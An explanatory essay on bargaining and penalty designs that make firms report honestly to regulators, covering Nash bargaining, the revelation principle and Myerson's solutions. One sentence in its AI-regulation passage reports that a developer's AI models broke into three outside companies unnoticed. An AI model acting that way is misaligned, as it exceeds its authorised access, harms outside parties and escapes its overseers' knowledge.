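# Getting firms to report honestly to regulators through bargaining and penalties

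## The reporting problem and the terms needed to analyse it

Regulators depend on the firms they regulate for many of the facts they act on. A drug agency reads the manufacturer's trial results, and a telecommunications regulator starts from the network owner's account of its costs. A firm may gain by withholding or slanting such facts, because an agency that knows more can write stricter rules. Economists and lawyers have therefore looked for forms of negotiation and penalty that make honest reporting the firm's best choice. Much of the economic work belongs to mechanism design, the study of rules for making decisions when the participants have information the rule-maker lacks.

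In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court described the power at issue as the power to get information from the people best able to supply it and "most interested in not doing so". *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) uses that passage as its motto and analyses information gathering as a strategic game between agency and industry.

### Why agencies rely on industry for facts

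An agency needs to know whether a problem exists, what causes it, which remedies are available and what each would cost. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to work out how far heat, under-inflation, tyre design and vehicle design each contributed. An agency considering a new requirement also needs to know how soon manufacturers could fit the change into their production schedules. Academic research can answer general questions, such as how a pollutant travels through groundwater, but it seldom covers how a particular plant works.

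Firms pick up this knowledge in the ordinary course of business, from tests, complaints and long experience with their processes. Coglianese and colleagues cite the general view that chemical companies knew about the health risks of vinyl chloride decades before the government could have. Independent research is often a poor substitute. When David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine to their products, the agency's chemists ran hundreds of tests on tobacco, paper and filters, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have carried the nicotine. Neither effort produced anything useful, and the better evidence came from inside the industry, including the companies' patent applications.

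Depending on firms for information does not give an agency a reason to trust them, and an agency that relies on one firm's account risks writing a biased rule. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators not to rely on all, or perhaps even most, of the information that industry volunteers.

### What a legal duty leaves unsettled

A US agency can compel firms to report only where Congress has given it the authority. The FDA, for example, had no general subpoena power to use against the tobacco companies. A firm can usually challenge a subpoena through several stages of administrative and judicial review. The White House budget office estimated in 2003 that 38.4 per cent of authorised information requests were mandatory, backed by civil or criminal sanctions. Another 39.7 per cent were conditions for obtaining or keeping a benefit, and the remaining 21.9 per cent were voluntary.

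Even when a firm has a duty to report and responds, the agency must have known what to ask, since firms rarely volunteer more than a demand covers. An omission from a thick file is also harder to detect than a failure to file anything. The Toxic Substances Control Act obliges firms to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances. When the agency waived penalties for five years for firms that came forward, companies produced 11,000 old studies that they had never submitted. Coglianese and colleagues read this as a sign that non-disclosure can be extensive. Some of the companies replied that the rules had been ambiguous until the agency issued new guidance, so the number of missing studies does not show how many firms had hidden them on purpose.

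The Oraflex case is less ambiguous. Eli Lilly's application to market the drug left out deaths among overseas users. The company later pleaded guilty and withdrew the drug, which by then had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States. Lilly had to submit its evidence to get approval, but that requirement gave the agency no easy way to notice what was missing.

The same weakness affects proposals to make AI developers publish information about their systems. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an agency can cheaply draft a disclosure rule that demands everything "relevant" or "material", but needs technical expertise to ask useful questions and money to verify the answers. The evidence they cite on disclosure without enforcement is mixed. Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that the benefits of international accounting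 standards were concentrated in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. Honigsberg found benefits from hedge fund disclosure without such enforcement, though in a market with sophisticated customers.

Sometimes the firm does not have the facts either. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic learned only from a later review of its records that its models had broken into three outside companies. A penalty for false reports cannot make a firm report facts that nobody there has noticed, though it may give the firm a reason to look. It may also give the firm a reason not to look, since Coglianese and colleagues observe that firms have an interest in never generating information that would help an agency regulate them. Separately, the Institute for Law & AI finds it far from clear whether existing incident-reporting laws covered the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company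 that hosts AI models.

### The cost of disclosing and the data disclosed

A firm negotiating over a report has private information about how much disclosure would cost it and about what the data show. These two kinds of private information need to be treated differently.

The cost of disclosure has several sources. Records may reveal trade secrets to competitors. Assembling them may delay a product, and plaintiffs or prosecutors may later use them as evidence. Disclosure may also anger other firms in the industry, which benefit as long as every firm stays silent. The size of the cost depends on the firm's plans, its rivals and its lawyers' guesses about lawsuits that may never come. No inspector can measure the total, so the regulator gets only the firm's own claim, which the firm usually has a reason to inflate.

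*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the French economist's work on regulation, gives the example of a network owner that must let competitors use its lines. The owner may exaggerate the cost of access to get a higher price and perhaps to drive the competitors out. If it serves its own customers over the same lines, the exaggeration partly hurts the owner too, because it implies that the owner's own service is also expensive, and the regulator will restrict that service accordingly. If access requires new facilities, the owner can overstate the cost without weakening the case for its own service. So even when a regulator cannot check a cost claim, it can occasionally discourage exaggeration by attaching consequences to the claim.

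Data are different because they leave traces outside the report. An auditor can compare a log with a supplier's invoices, or a count of injuries with hospital records. The overseas deaths missing from the Oraflex application, for example, were eventually discovered. But data are only partly verifiable, because checking them costs money, covers only a sample and may come too late.

This limits what penalties can do. An agency can fine a firm for a false count once there is evidence. It can hardly fine a firm for saying that disclosure would cost 60 when the true figure is 20, because there is normally no evidence to prove the claim false. For cost claims, it has to set the terms so that a firm gains nothing by exaggerating. The two kinds of information are also linked in practice. A firm whose records show many injuries has more lawsuits to fear from releasing them, so a high claimed cost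 may be a clue to what the records show.

### What the two sides can trade

Bargains between regulators and firms seldom involve money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that regulators rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise firms that sell directly to the public. Most of what an agency can offer is relief of some kind. The two sides can negotiate a report's scope (every record or a sample), its timing (before or after a product launch) and who gets to read it. Confidentiality matters a lot to firms that fear their competitors. US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public-records requests, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the exemption covers almost any business information that firms submit voluntarily.

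Coglianese and colleagues collect cases of more elaborate bargains. The EPA was investigating health complaints from people who lived near large animal feedlots and wanted the operators to install air monitors, so it reportedly offered them amnesty for any Clean Air Act violations the monitors revealed. Under Project XL, which began in the mid-1990s, the EPA waived certain permit requirements for an Intel semiconductor plant in Arizona in exchange for an alternative plan to reduce air pollution. Firms that applied for such waivers had to supply substantial information about their methods and accept continuing monitoring. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts employers from regular inspections if they have a strong safety record and let its staff review their records and interview their workers on site.

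Faster approval also belongs on the list. A firm that repeatedly needs an agency's permission has reason to fear that the agency will stall its next application, and will give something up to avoid the delay.

One objection to such bargains is that industry has captured the agency. Coglianese and colleagues accept part of this objection, but argue that favours to an individual firm can serve the public, provided the firm gives up information that leads to a better rule. That defence works only if the information is true and worth the favour, and a trade does not guarantee either.

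### A numerical example

A regulator wants a set of records from one firm and values them at 100. Disclosing them costs the firm 20 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4. The regulator knows these odds, but only the firm knows its actual cost. A "payment" may be any concession the firm values, such as a lighter inspection schedule, and for simplicity it costs the regulator as much as it benefits the firm. If they agree on a payment *p*, the regulator gains 100 − *p* and the firm gains *p* minus its cost. If they don't agree, each gets zero.

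| Firm's cost | Probability | Joint gain from disclosure | Payments that leave neither side worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 80 | 20 to 100 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 to 100 |

Disclosure is worth more than it costs in both cases, so if the regulator could see the cost, the parties would only have to divide the gain. But a firm whose cost is 20 can claim that it is 60. The regulator risks losing the records altogether if it offers less than 60, and may be paying three times the cost of disclosure if it offers 60. The figure of 100 applies only if the records are accurate, and doctored records might be worth nothing.

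The firm's cost is its *private information*, and economists call its value, 20 or 60, the firm's *type*. *Verifiable information* means facts that the firm can prove or the regulator can check. The contents of the records are at least partly verifiable, but the cost is not.

The *disagreement point* is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they do not agree, here zero for each. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one agreement from the parties' possible payoffs, given that point. One such rule splits the joint gain equally. The *participation constraint* requires that a party do at least as well by taking part as by refusing. A payment of 40 meets this constraint for a firm with a cost of 20 but not for a firm with a cost of 60.

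Rules have *incentive compatibility* if reporting the truth is each party's best choice under them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits the concept to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced it in 1972, and assumes that people tell the truth only if it serves them. Hurwicz's version requires truth to be the best choice whatever the other participants do. Later economists also used a weaker version, in which truth need only be best on average, given what each participant expects of the others. The two versions are equivalent when only one firm is reporting.

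A promise to pay whatever cost the firm names fails this test, because a firm with a cost of 20 would name 60 and keep the extra 40. A flat payment of 60 passes, because the payment doesn't depend on what the firm reports. The low-cost firm still gains 40, but without lying. That gain is an *information rent*, the profit a regulator must leave a firm in order to get a truthful report.

A *menu* is a set of terms designed so that the firm's choice among them reveals its private information. Some US regulators have let firms choose between having their costs reimbursed and working under a price cap. A firm that expects low costs will prefer the cap, because it keeps what it saves. Negotiation can have a similar effect without a formal menu, since a firm that expects low costs will argue for the cap.

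*Commitment* is the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to its stated rules, including costly audits and penalties. It can fail when an agency promises gentle treatment but tightens the terms after seeing the data, or when it threatens an audit but then finds it too expensive to carry out. A firm that foresees either will discount what the agency says. *Limited liability* is the upper limit on what a firm can lose, set by statute or by the firm's assets. A firm with assets of 50 can lose at most 50, even if the agency threatens a fine of 500.

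A *failure penalty* is a charge imposed because the parties reached no agreement, whether or not anyone lied. Suppose a statute gave the regulator and the firm in the example 90 days to settle their terms, and charged the firm 30 if they failed. The firm's payoff at the disagreement point would drop from zero to −30. A firm with a cost of 60 would then need a payment of at least 30 to do as well by accepting as by refusing, whereas before it needed 60. If talks failed, a firm that had bluffed about its cost would face the same charge as one that had told the truth and found the offer too low.

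A *misreporting penalty* is a charge that a firm owes because someone has found its report to be false or missing. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, firms that failed to report required information faced a maximum fine of $25,000 a day for each violation (Coglianese and colleagues, 2004). The agency has to discover and prove the omission to collect such a fine, whereas it can collect a failure penalty by showing only that the deadline passed without an agreement. A firm owes no failure penalty if it signs on the last day and then submits falsified records, and it owes no misreporting penalty if it states its costs honestly but refuses to agree.

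## Bargaining solutions and why they reward exaggeration, 1950–1981

The participation constraints in the numerical example allow any payment from 20 to 100 for a low-cost firm, so predicting the payment requires a theory of bargaining. Later work builds mostly on the theory in *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950). He had in mind cases such as an employer facing a union, or two states negotiating over trade, where both sides can gain from a deal but want different terms.

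Nash assumed that the two parties are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". A regulator negotiating over a firm's disclosure costs lacks that knowledge, and the firm can take advantage of this to demand more.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash described each possible agreement only by the payoffs it gives the two parties. He measured payoffs in utility, a numerical scale on which a party values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The parties may also agree to choose between two deals by lottery, which makes the set of possible payoffs convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

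Nash listed properties that a reasonable solution should have, rather than modelling offers and counter-offers. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them in their modern form as four axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that no other agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other. *Symmetry* requires equal payoffs when the two parties' positions are identical. *Scale invariance* requires that multiplying a party's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the agreement, because the new numbers describe the same preferences. *Contraction independence* requires that if some options disappear but the agreement the parties would have chosen remains available, they still choose it.

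Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is a party's payoff from the agreement and d is its payoff if talks fail.

The proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the product-maximising agreement gives each party 1. No available agreement can then give payoffs that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an agreement with (1, 1) would produce a product above the maximum of 1. The set of options can therefore be enlarged into a symmetrical set whose payoffs also add up to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the choice of (1, 1) from the larger set, and contraction independence then requires the same choice from the original set.

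The product rule doesn't always produce equal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale. When the parties can pay each other and each values money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives them equal money profits.

That is the situation in the running example. The regulator gains 100 − *p* and a firm with cost *c* gains *p* − *c*, so equal gains require

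*p* = (100 + *c*)/2.

An honest firm with a cost of 20 receives 60, and each side gains 40. An honest firm with a cost of 60 receives 80, and each side gains 20.

### Choosing threats first

In Nash's 1950 model, neither party can affect the other without its consent. Regulators don't fit this model, since an agency can send inspectors or hold up a licence without the firm's consent. Nash extended the theory to such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the parties bargain from there towards an enforceable agreement.

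Suppose the regulator threatens an inspection that would cost the firm 25 and the regulator 5. Splitting the gains equally from this new disagreement point lowers the payment to the low-cost firm from 60 to 50. The payment falls by half the difference between the two harms, so a threat is worth making only if it would hurt the other side more. The regulator doesn't spend the 5 if the firm signs, but the firm must believe that the regulator would otherwise carry out the inspection, so the regulator must be able to commit to it. A failure penalty set by statute also works by changing the disagreement point.

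Nash also wanted to show that self-interested negotiators could reach the product rule without an arbitrator. In his demand game, as Kıbrıs describes it, each party names the payoff it wants. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If the demands are incompatible, the parties usually get their disagreement payoffs, but with some probability they still get what they asked for. As that probability shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

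### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction independence has been the most disputed of the four axioms. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself expressed misgivings about it in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that if the removed options favoured one party, that party's share should arguably fall. For example, if a law caps payments at 70, the low-cost firm loses its best outcomes and the regulator loses none of its own, but the Nash payment stays at 60.

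Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept three of Nash's four axioms and replaced the fourth, contraction independence, with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible payoff stays the same.

The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose the payoffs from two parties' best agreements lie on straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0). The Nash rule picks (75, 75). If new options then move the upper boundary to a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70), the second party could get more than before for almost every payoff to the first. But the Nash rule now picks (100, 70), so the second party's payoff falls from 75 to 70.

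The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the most each party could gain without leaving the other worse off than if they had no deal. It then picks the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains. In the case just described, both would move from 75 to about 77. In the running example without a cap, either side could gain at most 80 from a deal with the low-cost firm, so the payment is 60, as under the Nash rule. With the cap of 70, the firm could gain at most 50, and the payment drops to about 51.

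### What a firm gains by overstating its cost

All these calculations use the firm's true cost. If the regulator knows only the cost the firm claims, the Nash payment becomes (100 + claimed cost)/2. For a firm whose true cost is 20, the results are as follows.

| Cost claimed | Payment | Firm's true gain | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 95 | 75 | 5 |
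| 110 | No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Claiming 60 makes a joint gain of 80 look like 40. The firm receives half of the visible 40 and keeps all of the hidden 40, for a total of 60. Each extra unit of claimed cost raises its payment by half a unit. The regulator's expected gain is 32 if every firm is honest, but only 20 if low-cost firms always claim 60. The threatened inspection would lower every payment in the table by 10, so claiming 60 would still earn the firm an extra 20.

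If the firm claims a cost above 100, the talks end because the regulator sees no deal worth making. A firm that knows the records are worth 100 will therefore claim just under 100 if the regulator would believe any figure. In the example, the regulator knows the cost is either 20 or 60, so 60 is the highest claim it could believe. If an agency can narrow the range of plausible costs, perhaps by looking at what similar firms spend, it can limit how much a firm exaggerates even if it can never prove that the firm lied.

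Uncertainty about how much the agency values the records also discourages the firm from exaggerating. Suppose they might be worth only 50 to the agency. A claim of 60 would then end the talks, whereas an honest firm would receive 35 and gain 15. Lying gets the firm an extra 20 when the records are worth 100, so it does better to lie unless the chance of the lower valuation exceeds four in seven. If the agency announces how badly it needs the records, it removes this deterrent.

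### Misstated attitudes to risk

The first formal results on misstated preferences concerned a different lie, about attitudes to risk. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two parties who divide a single good under the Nash rule. Everyone knows that each party wants more of the good, so a party can misstate only its attitude to risk. It may claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, but not to enjoy risk.

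Under the Nash rule, a more risk-averse party gets less because it fears a breakdown more. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. They must agree on the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union, and the country wants it high. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash tariff is 0.5. If only the country is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to one third. If only the Union is similarly risk-averse, it rises to two thirds. Each side therefore does best to claim risk neutrality whatever the other claims, and when both do so the tariff is 0.5.

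Crawford and Varian found the same in general. Each party claims to be risk-neutral, and they split the good equally. Claiming risk neutrality is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each party's best choice whatever the other reports. Yakar Kannai had reached a similar conclusion for several goods when the parties' rankings of the possible bundles are public. Each party then reports the least risk-averse utility consistent with its ranking.

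Lying does not affect both parties equally. In an example from Gómez (2003), *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, the more risk-averse party would get a third of the goods if both reported honestly, but gets half when both report strategically. Its gain comes at the expense of the other party, which is already as close to risk-neutral as the rules allow and so cannot understate its risk aversion.

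Gómez also questions the ban on claiming to like risk. An arbitrator could impose the ban, but it is hard to see why a party willing to lie would observe it in an ordinary negotiation. Without the ban, no strategy is dominant. If the claims leave the set of payoffs non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Any efficient division that both parties prefer to the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. In the same example, the more risk-averse party may get anything from a quarter to a half, and a party that can commit to its claim first can choose the division.

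These results are useful to a regulator mainly as a comparison. A firm that overstates its cost misstates which deals it would accept, and nobody can assume that its ranking of deals is public. The equal split in Crawford and Varian depends on everyone knowing that ranking.

### Several goods and several parties

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) lets two parties misstate their rankings as well. The parties divide several goods. Each reports a utility function, which must be increasing and cannot be risk-loving, and proposes how to break ties. The results hold for a class of bargaining solutions that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

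Sobel compared the outcomes with those of a market in which both parties have equal incomes. In this market, each party starts with half of every good and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand, with neither allowed to buy more of a good than exists. He showed that any division such a market could produce from the parties' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they lie about their preferences.

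The claims that support these equilibria are linear, meaning that each party claims it would trade one good for another at a fixed rate, however much of each it has. For example, a regulator and a firm might bargain over how much confidentiality and delay the firm will get. If the regulator claims that a unit of confidentiality is always worth two units of delay, the firm can get at most a bundle worth half the total at that rate. The firm picks the bundle it truly likes best within that limit and gets it by claiming the same rate. Both sides have misstated their preferences, but each gets the bundle it truly prefers at that rate.

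Sobel's result does not guarantee that the parties will reach such an outcome. They may have several market-like divisions to choose from, and Gómez points out that Sobel also found equilibria in non-linear claims.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the analysis to any number of parties, each starting with its own goods, and to every bargaining rule that is Pareto optimal and leaves nobody worse off than if they fail to agree. For more than two parties, he also had to assume that everyone prefers a bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. The outcomes of equilibria in which the parties claim linear utilities then match the market outcomes for their true preferences, given what each party owns at the start.

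Kıbrıs obtained a similar result for a public good, which everyone consumes in the same quantity and whose cost the parties must share. The equilibria with linear claims produce Lindahl allocations, in which each party pays its own price per unit and, at those prices, all parties want the same quantity. For this result he needed the additional assumption even with two parties.

None of this work deals with false data, such as doctored records from a firm. The parties lie about how much they want the goods, but the goods themselves are what they appear to be.

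### Whether another rule would remove the incentive

A claim about disclosure costs can be read as a claim about the disagreement point, because a firm that says disclosure would cost it 60 is saying that keeping the records to itself is worth 60. Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known solutions give a party more when its own disagreement payoff rises. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions among those under which a party never loses from such a rise. (The egalitarian solution equalises the parties' gains.) This property seems fair when the disagreement payoff is a known fact, but it rewards exaggeration when the payoff is only a claim.

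In the running example, all three solutions give the same payment formula, so switching between them changes nothing. With a cap of 70, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give different payments, but a low-cost firm still gains by exaggerating its cost under either rule. Claiming a cost of 60 raises its payment from 60 to the cap of 70 under the Nash rule, and from about 51 to 68 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The firm therefore gains more from lying under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, although its total payment is lower.

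Changing the parties' bargaining power doesn't help much either. If the firm receives a share *a* of the apparent joint gain, the payment is 100*a* + (1 − *a*) × claimed cost. The reward for exaggeration disappears only when *a* = 1 and the firm takes the regulator's entire gain. When *a* = 0, the regulator has all the bargaining power and pays exactly what the firm claims, so the payment rises by the full amount of any exaggeration.

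Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, reach a more general conclusion about negotiation methods whose outcome changes smoothly with the parties' preferences and starting point. If such a method always produces a Pareto-efficient agreement between two parties, a party that knows the other's preferences can manipulate it. A flat payment avoids this problem, but a regulator that sets the payment below 60 loses every deal with a high-cost firm. Rules that require honesty from the start may have to accept some similar loss.

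### When mutual lying wastes a deal

When parties divide all of a single good, lies affect only who gets what. The same is true in the running example as long as the talks succeed, because disclosure is worth more than it costs and the payment is a transfer. Suppose the regulator also lies and says the records are worth only 70 to it. The firm claims a cost of 60, so they settle on a payment of 65 and the firm hands over the records. If the regulator says 50 instead, its stated value is below the firm's claimed cost, so the talks fail and the parties lose a joint gain of 80.

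If each side could predict the other's claim, they would avoid a breakdown. Both sides naming the same figure, anywhere from 20 to 100, can be an equilibrium, since the talks would end if the firm asked for more or the regulator offered less. But there are also equilibria with no deal. If the firm claims at least 100 and the regulator says the records are worth no more than 20, neither can profitably rescue the deal by changing only its own claim. Gómez finds something similar in his model, where the coin toss that follows when both sides claim too much may be inefficient.

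With several goods, the market-like equilibrium outcomes that Sobel and Kıbrıs describe are efficient, but others may not be. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could steer the parties towards the market-like ones by publishing the result or by accepting only linear claims. In one of his public-good examples, the bargaining rule gives all the power to one party or the other depending on the first party's claim, and the additional assumption fails. By his numbers, the parties produce 0.7 units of the good in equilibrium, although both would be better off with 0.8.

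Whether a deal is efficient also depends on the example's simplifying assumption about what the regulator loses by making concessions. If the agency concedes by inspecting less, and each skipped inspection harms the public more than it saves the firm, an exaggerated claim causes a net loss even when the two sides reach a deal.

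## Honest reporting as a constraint on bargaining, 1979–1984

Under the Nash rule and its main alternatives, a low-cost firm gains by claiming a high cost. From the late 1970s, economists instead worked out which agreements the parties could reach while reporting honestly, and then asked which of those was best. Roger Myerson, an American economist who shared the 2007 Nobel prize, developed much of this theory.

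### The revelation principle

The approach depends on the revelation principle. If the parties can reach an outcome in an equilibrium of a negotiation, however much they lie, they can also reach it in an equilibrium where each reports honestly to a mediator.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. It starts with any equilibrium of any negotiation, meaning a set of strategies such that no party gains by changing its own. Each party then tells a mediator its type in confidence. The mediator works out what a party of that type would have done in the original negotiation, including any lie it would have told, and makes those moves for it, so the outcome is the same. A party that lied to the mediator would only make the mediator play some other type's strategy. The party could have played that strategy itself in the original negotiation,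 where it would not have gained by doing so. So no party gains by lying to the mediator as long as the others are honest.

In the running example, a firm facing the Nash rule claims a cost of 60 whether its true cost is 20 or 60, and receives 80 for its records. The equivalent honest rule pays 80 whatever the firm reports, so the firm no longer lies, but the regulator pays the same amount.

The principle shortens the search for a good rule. A regulator that wants to know the best result any negotiation could achieve can look only at rules that satisfy incentive compatibility and the participation constraint, instead of examining every possible procedure of offers, deadlines and counter-offers. Economists can write both conditions as inequalities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that once researchers have found the best honest rule, they can translate it back into a more realistic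 institution. Allan Gibbard published the first version of the principle in 1973, and several researchers, Myerson among them, independently extended it to parties who are uncertain about each other's types.

The principle does not guarantee that the parties will play the honest equilibrium, because the same rule may have others. For example, a flat payment of 60 gives a high-cost firm no gain from handing over its records, so it may hand them over in one equilibrium and refuse in another. Here the regulator can get the records by paying 61, but ruling out the other equilibria can be more expensive in other cases.

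The principle also assumes that the mediator can commit to the rule, following it even after learning everyone's type, and can run any such rule at no cost, according to Ohio State University lecture notes on the 1983 paper by Myerson and Satterthwaite. An agency would break the rule if it promised 60 and then offered 21 after the firm revealed a cost of 20.

### Myerson's first solution

The revelation principle identifies the agreements that are possible but doesn't choose among them. For that, Myerson used a formula from Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. They had extended Nash's product of gains to parties who don't know each other's types. In the extended version, every possible type of each party has its own term in the product, and the type's probability is the exponent. In the running example the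 product would be

(gain of a firm with cost 20)^0.6 × (gain of a firm with cost 60)^0.4 × (regulator's average gain).

Myerson's *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (working paper 1977, journal publication 1979) applies this product to a restricted set of plans. A plan states, for every possible report, how likely a deal is and on what terms. Myerson first discards every plan under which some type would gain by posing as another or by refusing to take part. He then picks the remaining plan with the largest product.

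In *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem*, Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1995) work through Myerson's example. Two parties may share the cost of a $100 project. Everyone knows that the project is worth $90 to the second party. It is worth $90 to the first party with probability 0.9 and $30 with probability 0.1, and only the first party knows which.

If the first party's value were public, the ordinary Nash rule would charge it $50 when the project is worth $90 to it and $20 when the project is worth $30. If the value were private, a party that values the project at $90 would claim $30 and save $30. Under Myerson's solution, a party that reports $90 gets the project for certain and pays $50.50 on average. A party that reports $30 pays nothing, but the project goes ahead only 44 per cent of the time. A party that values the project at $90 gains about $39.50 with either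 report, so it has no reason to lie.

The plan works because a party that values the project at $90 loses more when the project is given up than a party that values it at $30. No one has to check the report or impose a fine. But when the first party's value really is $30, the parties give up the project 56 per cent of the time, although it is worth $120 to them together and costs $100.

Zeng and colleagues also object that the second party can lose under the plan. When the first party reports $30 and the project goes ahead, the second party pays the full $100 for something worth $90 to it. It accepts the plan only because it expects to gain on average. They argue that an arbitrator who left a party worse off than with no agreement would lose his reputation once the facts came out. When they require that nobody lose in any case, the solution changes so that a party reporting $90 pays $50,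 and a party reporting $30 gets the project half the time and pays $10 when it does. This objection may matter more to an agency that has to defend each settlement in public than to one that settles with hundreds of firms and can let a bad deal average out.

### The 1984 solution and virtual utility

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived a second generalisation of Nash's solution from three new axioms. Kim (2022), in *Neutral public good mechanisms*, treats the random-dictatorship axiom as the key to understanding the solution. This axiom applies when each party has a clear plan it would impose if it had all the bargaining power, and each plan leaves the other party with no gain. Tossing a coin between the two plans is then a solution if no other honest and voluntary plan is at least as good for every type and better for some. The other two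 axioms cover changes to the model that don't affect the parties' decisions, and links between related bargaining problems.

The axiom determines the plan in the project example. If the first party could dictate, it would make the second party pay $90 and pay the remaining $10 itself, whether its own value for the project was high or low. If the second party could dictate, it would demand $90 from the first party, so the project would go ahead only if it was worth $90 to the first party. If a coin toss decides between these plans, a first party with the higher value always gets the project and pays $50 on average, while one with the lower value gets it half the time and pays $10 when it does. Zeng and colleagues reached the same plan by adding their requirement to Myerson's first solution.

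The plan still forgoes a good project half the time when the first party's value is $30. Myerson justified such losses with the idea of *virtual utility*. In *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, he explains that a party's virtual utility exaggerates how far its real preferences are from those of the false types that "jeopardize" it. Here the $30 party is in jeopardy because a party with a value of $90 would like to claim a value of $30. The $30 party can set itself apart only by acting as if it valued the project even less than it does.

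In this example, the low-value first party has a virtual value of $10. Together with the second party's $90, that equals the project's $100 cost, so the parties lose nothing on the virtual scale if they drop the project. If it goes ahead, the first party pays $10 and the second pays $90, and both have a virtual gain of zero. Nobody poses as a first party with a value of $90, so its virtual value is also $90, and each side gains $40. Measured in virtual utility, the plan is efficient and splits the gains equally in both cases, as the 1984 solution does in general.

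Kim also gives a practical reason to prefer the 1984 solution to a plan that maximises the parties' gains averaged over all types. Parties would agree on such a plan only if they chose it before learning their own types, but a firm negotiating over disclosure usually knows its costs already. If it argues for a plan that suits low-cost firms, it reveals that its own cost is low. Kim finds that the 1984 solution is not vulnerable to such leaks.

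### When both sides have something to hide

In the project example, only one party has private information, but an agency may also conceal how much it needs a firm's records. Myerson's Nobel lecture includes an example of a sale in which both sides have private information, and it applies directly to disclosure. Suppose disclosing the records costs the firm either 0 or 80 and they are worth either 100 or 20 to the regulator, with all four combinations equally likely. A deal is worthwhile unless the cost is 80 and the value is 20.

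If a mediator splits the difference between the two reports, a firm with no costs expects to gain 30 by being honest and 45 by claiming a cost of 80. Myerson looked for the best plan that treats the two sides alike and gives neither a reason to lie. Under that plan, the firm gets 50 when its cost is 0 and the value is 100. When only one of those conditions is true, the deal goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the side more eager to trade a gain of 20. The parties therefore lose a worthwhile deal in one case out of twelve.

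The mediator also has to collect the two reports separately. If a firm with no costs found out that the regulator had reported a value of 100, it would get 50 by reporting honestly but about 67 on average by claiming costs of 80.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that losses of this kind are unavoidable in a wide class of cases. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single indivisible item, who correspond here to the regulator and the firm. Each is risk-neutral and knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each is drawn from a known interval with positive probability density throughout. The intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile.

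Under these assumptions, no negotiation can meet all of the following conditions:

- honest reporting is each party's best choice when the other is honest;
- no type of either party expects to do worse than with no deal;
- nobody outside the negotiation adds money;
- a deal takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then.

By the revelation principle, the theorem covers bargaining procedures in which the parties lie as well as those in which they are honest.

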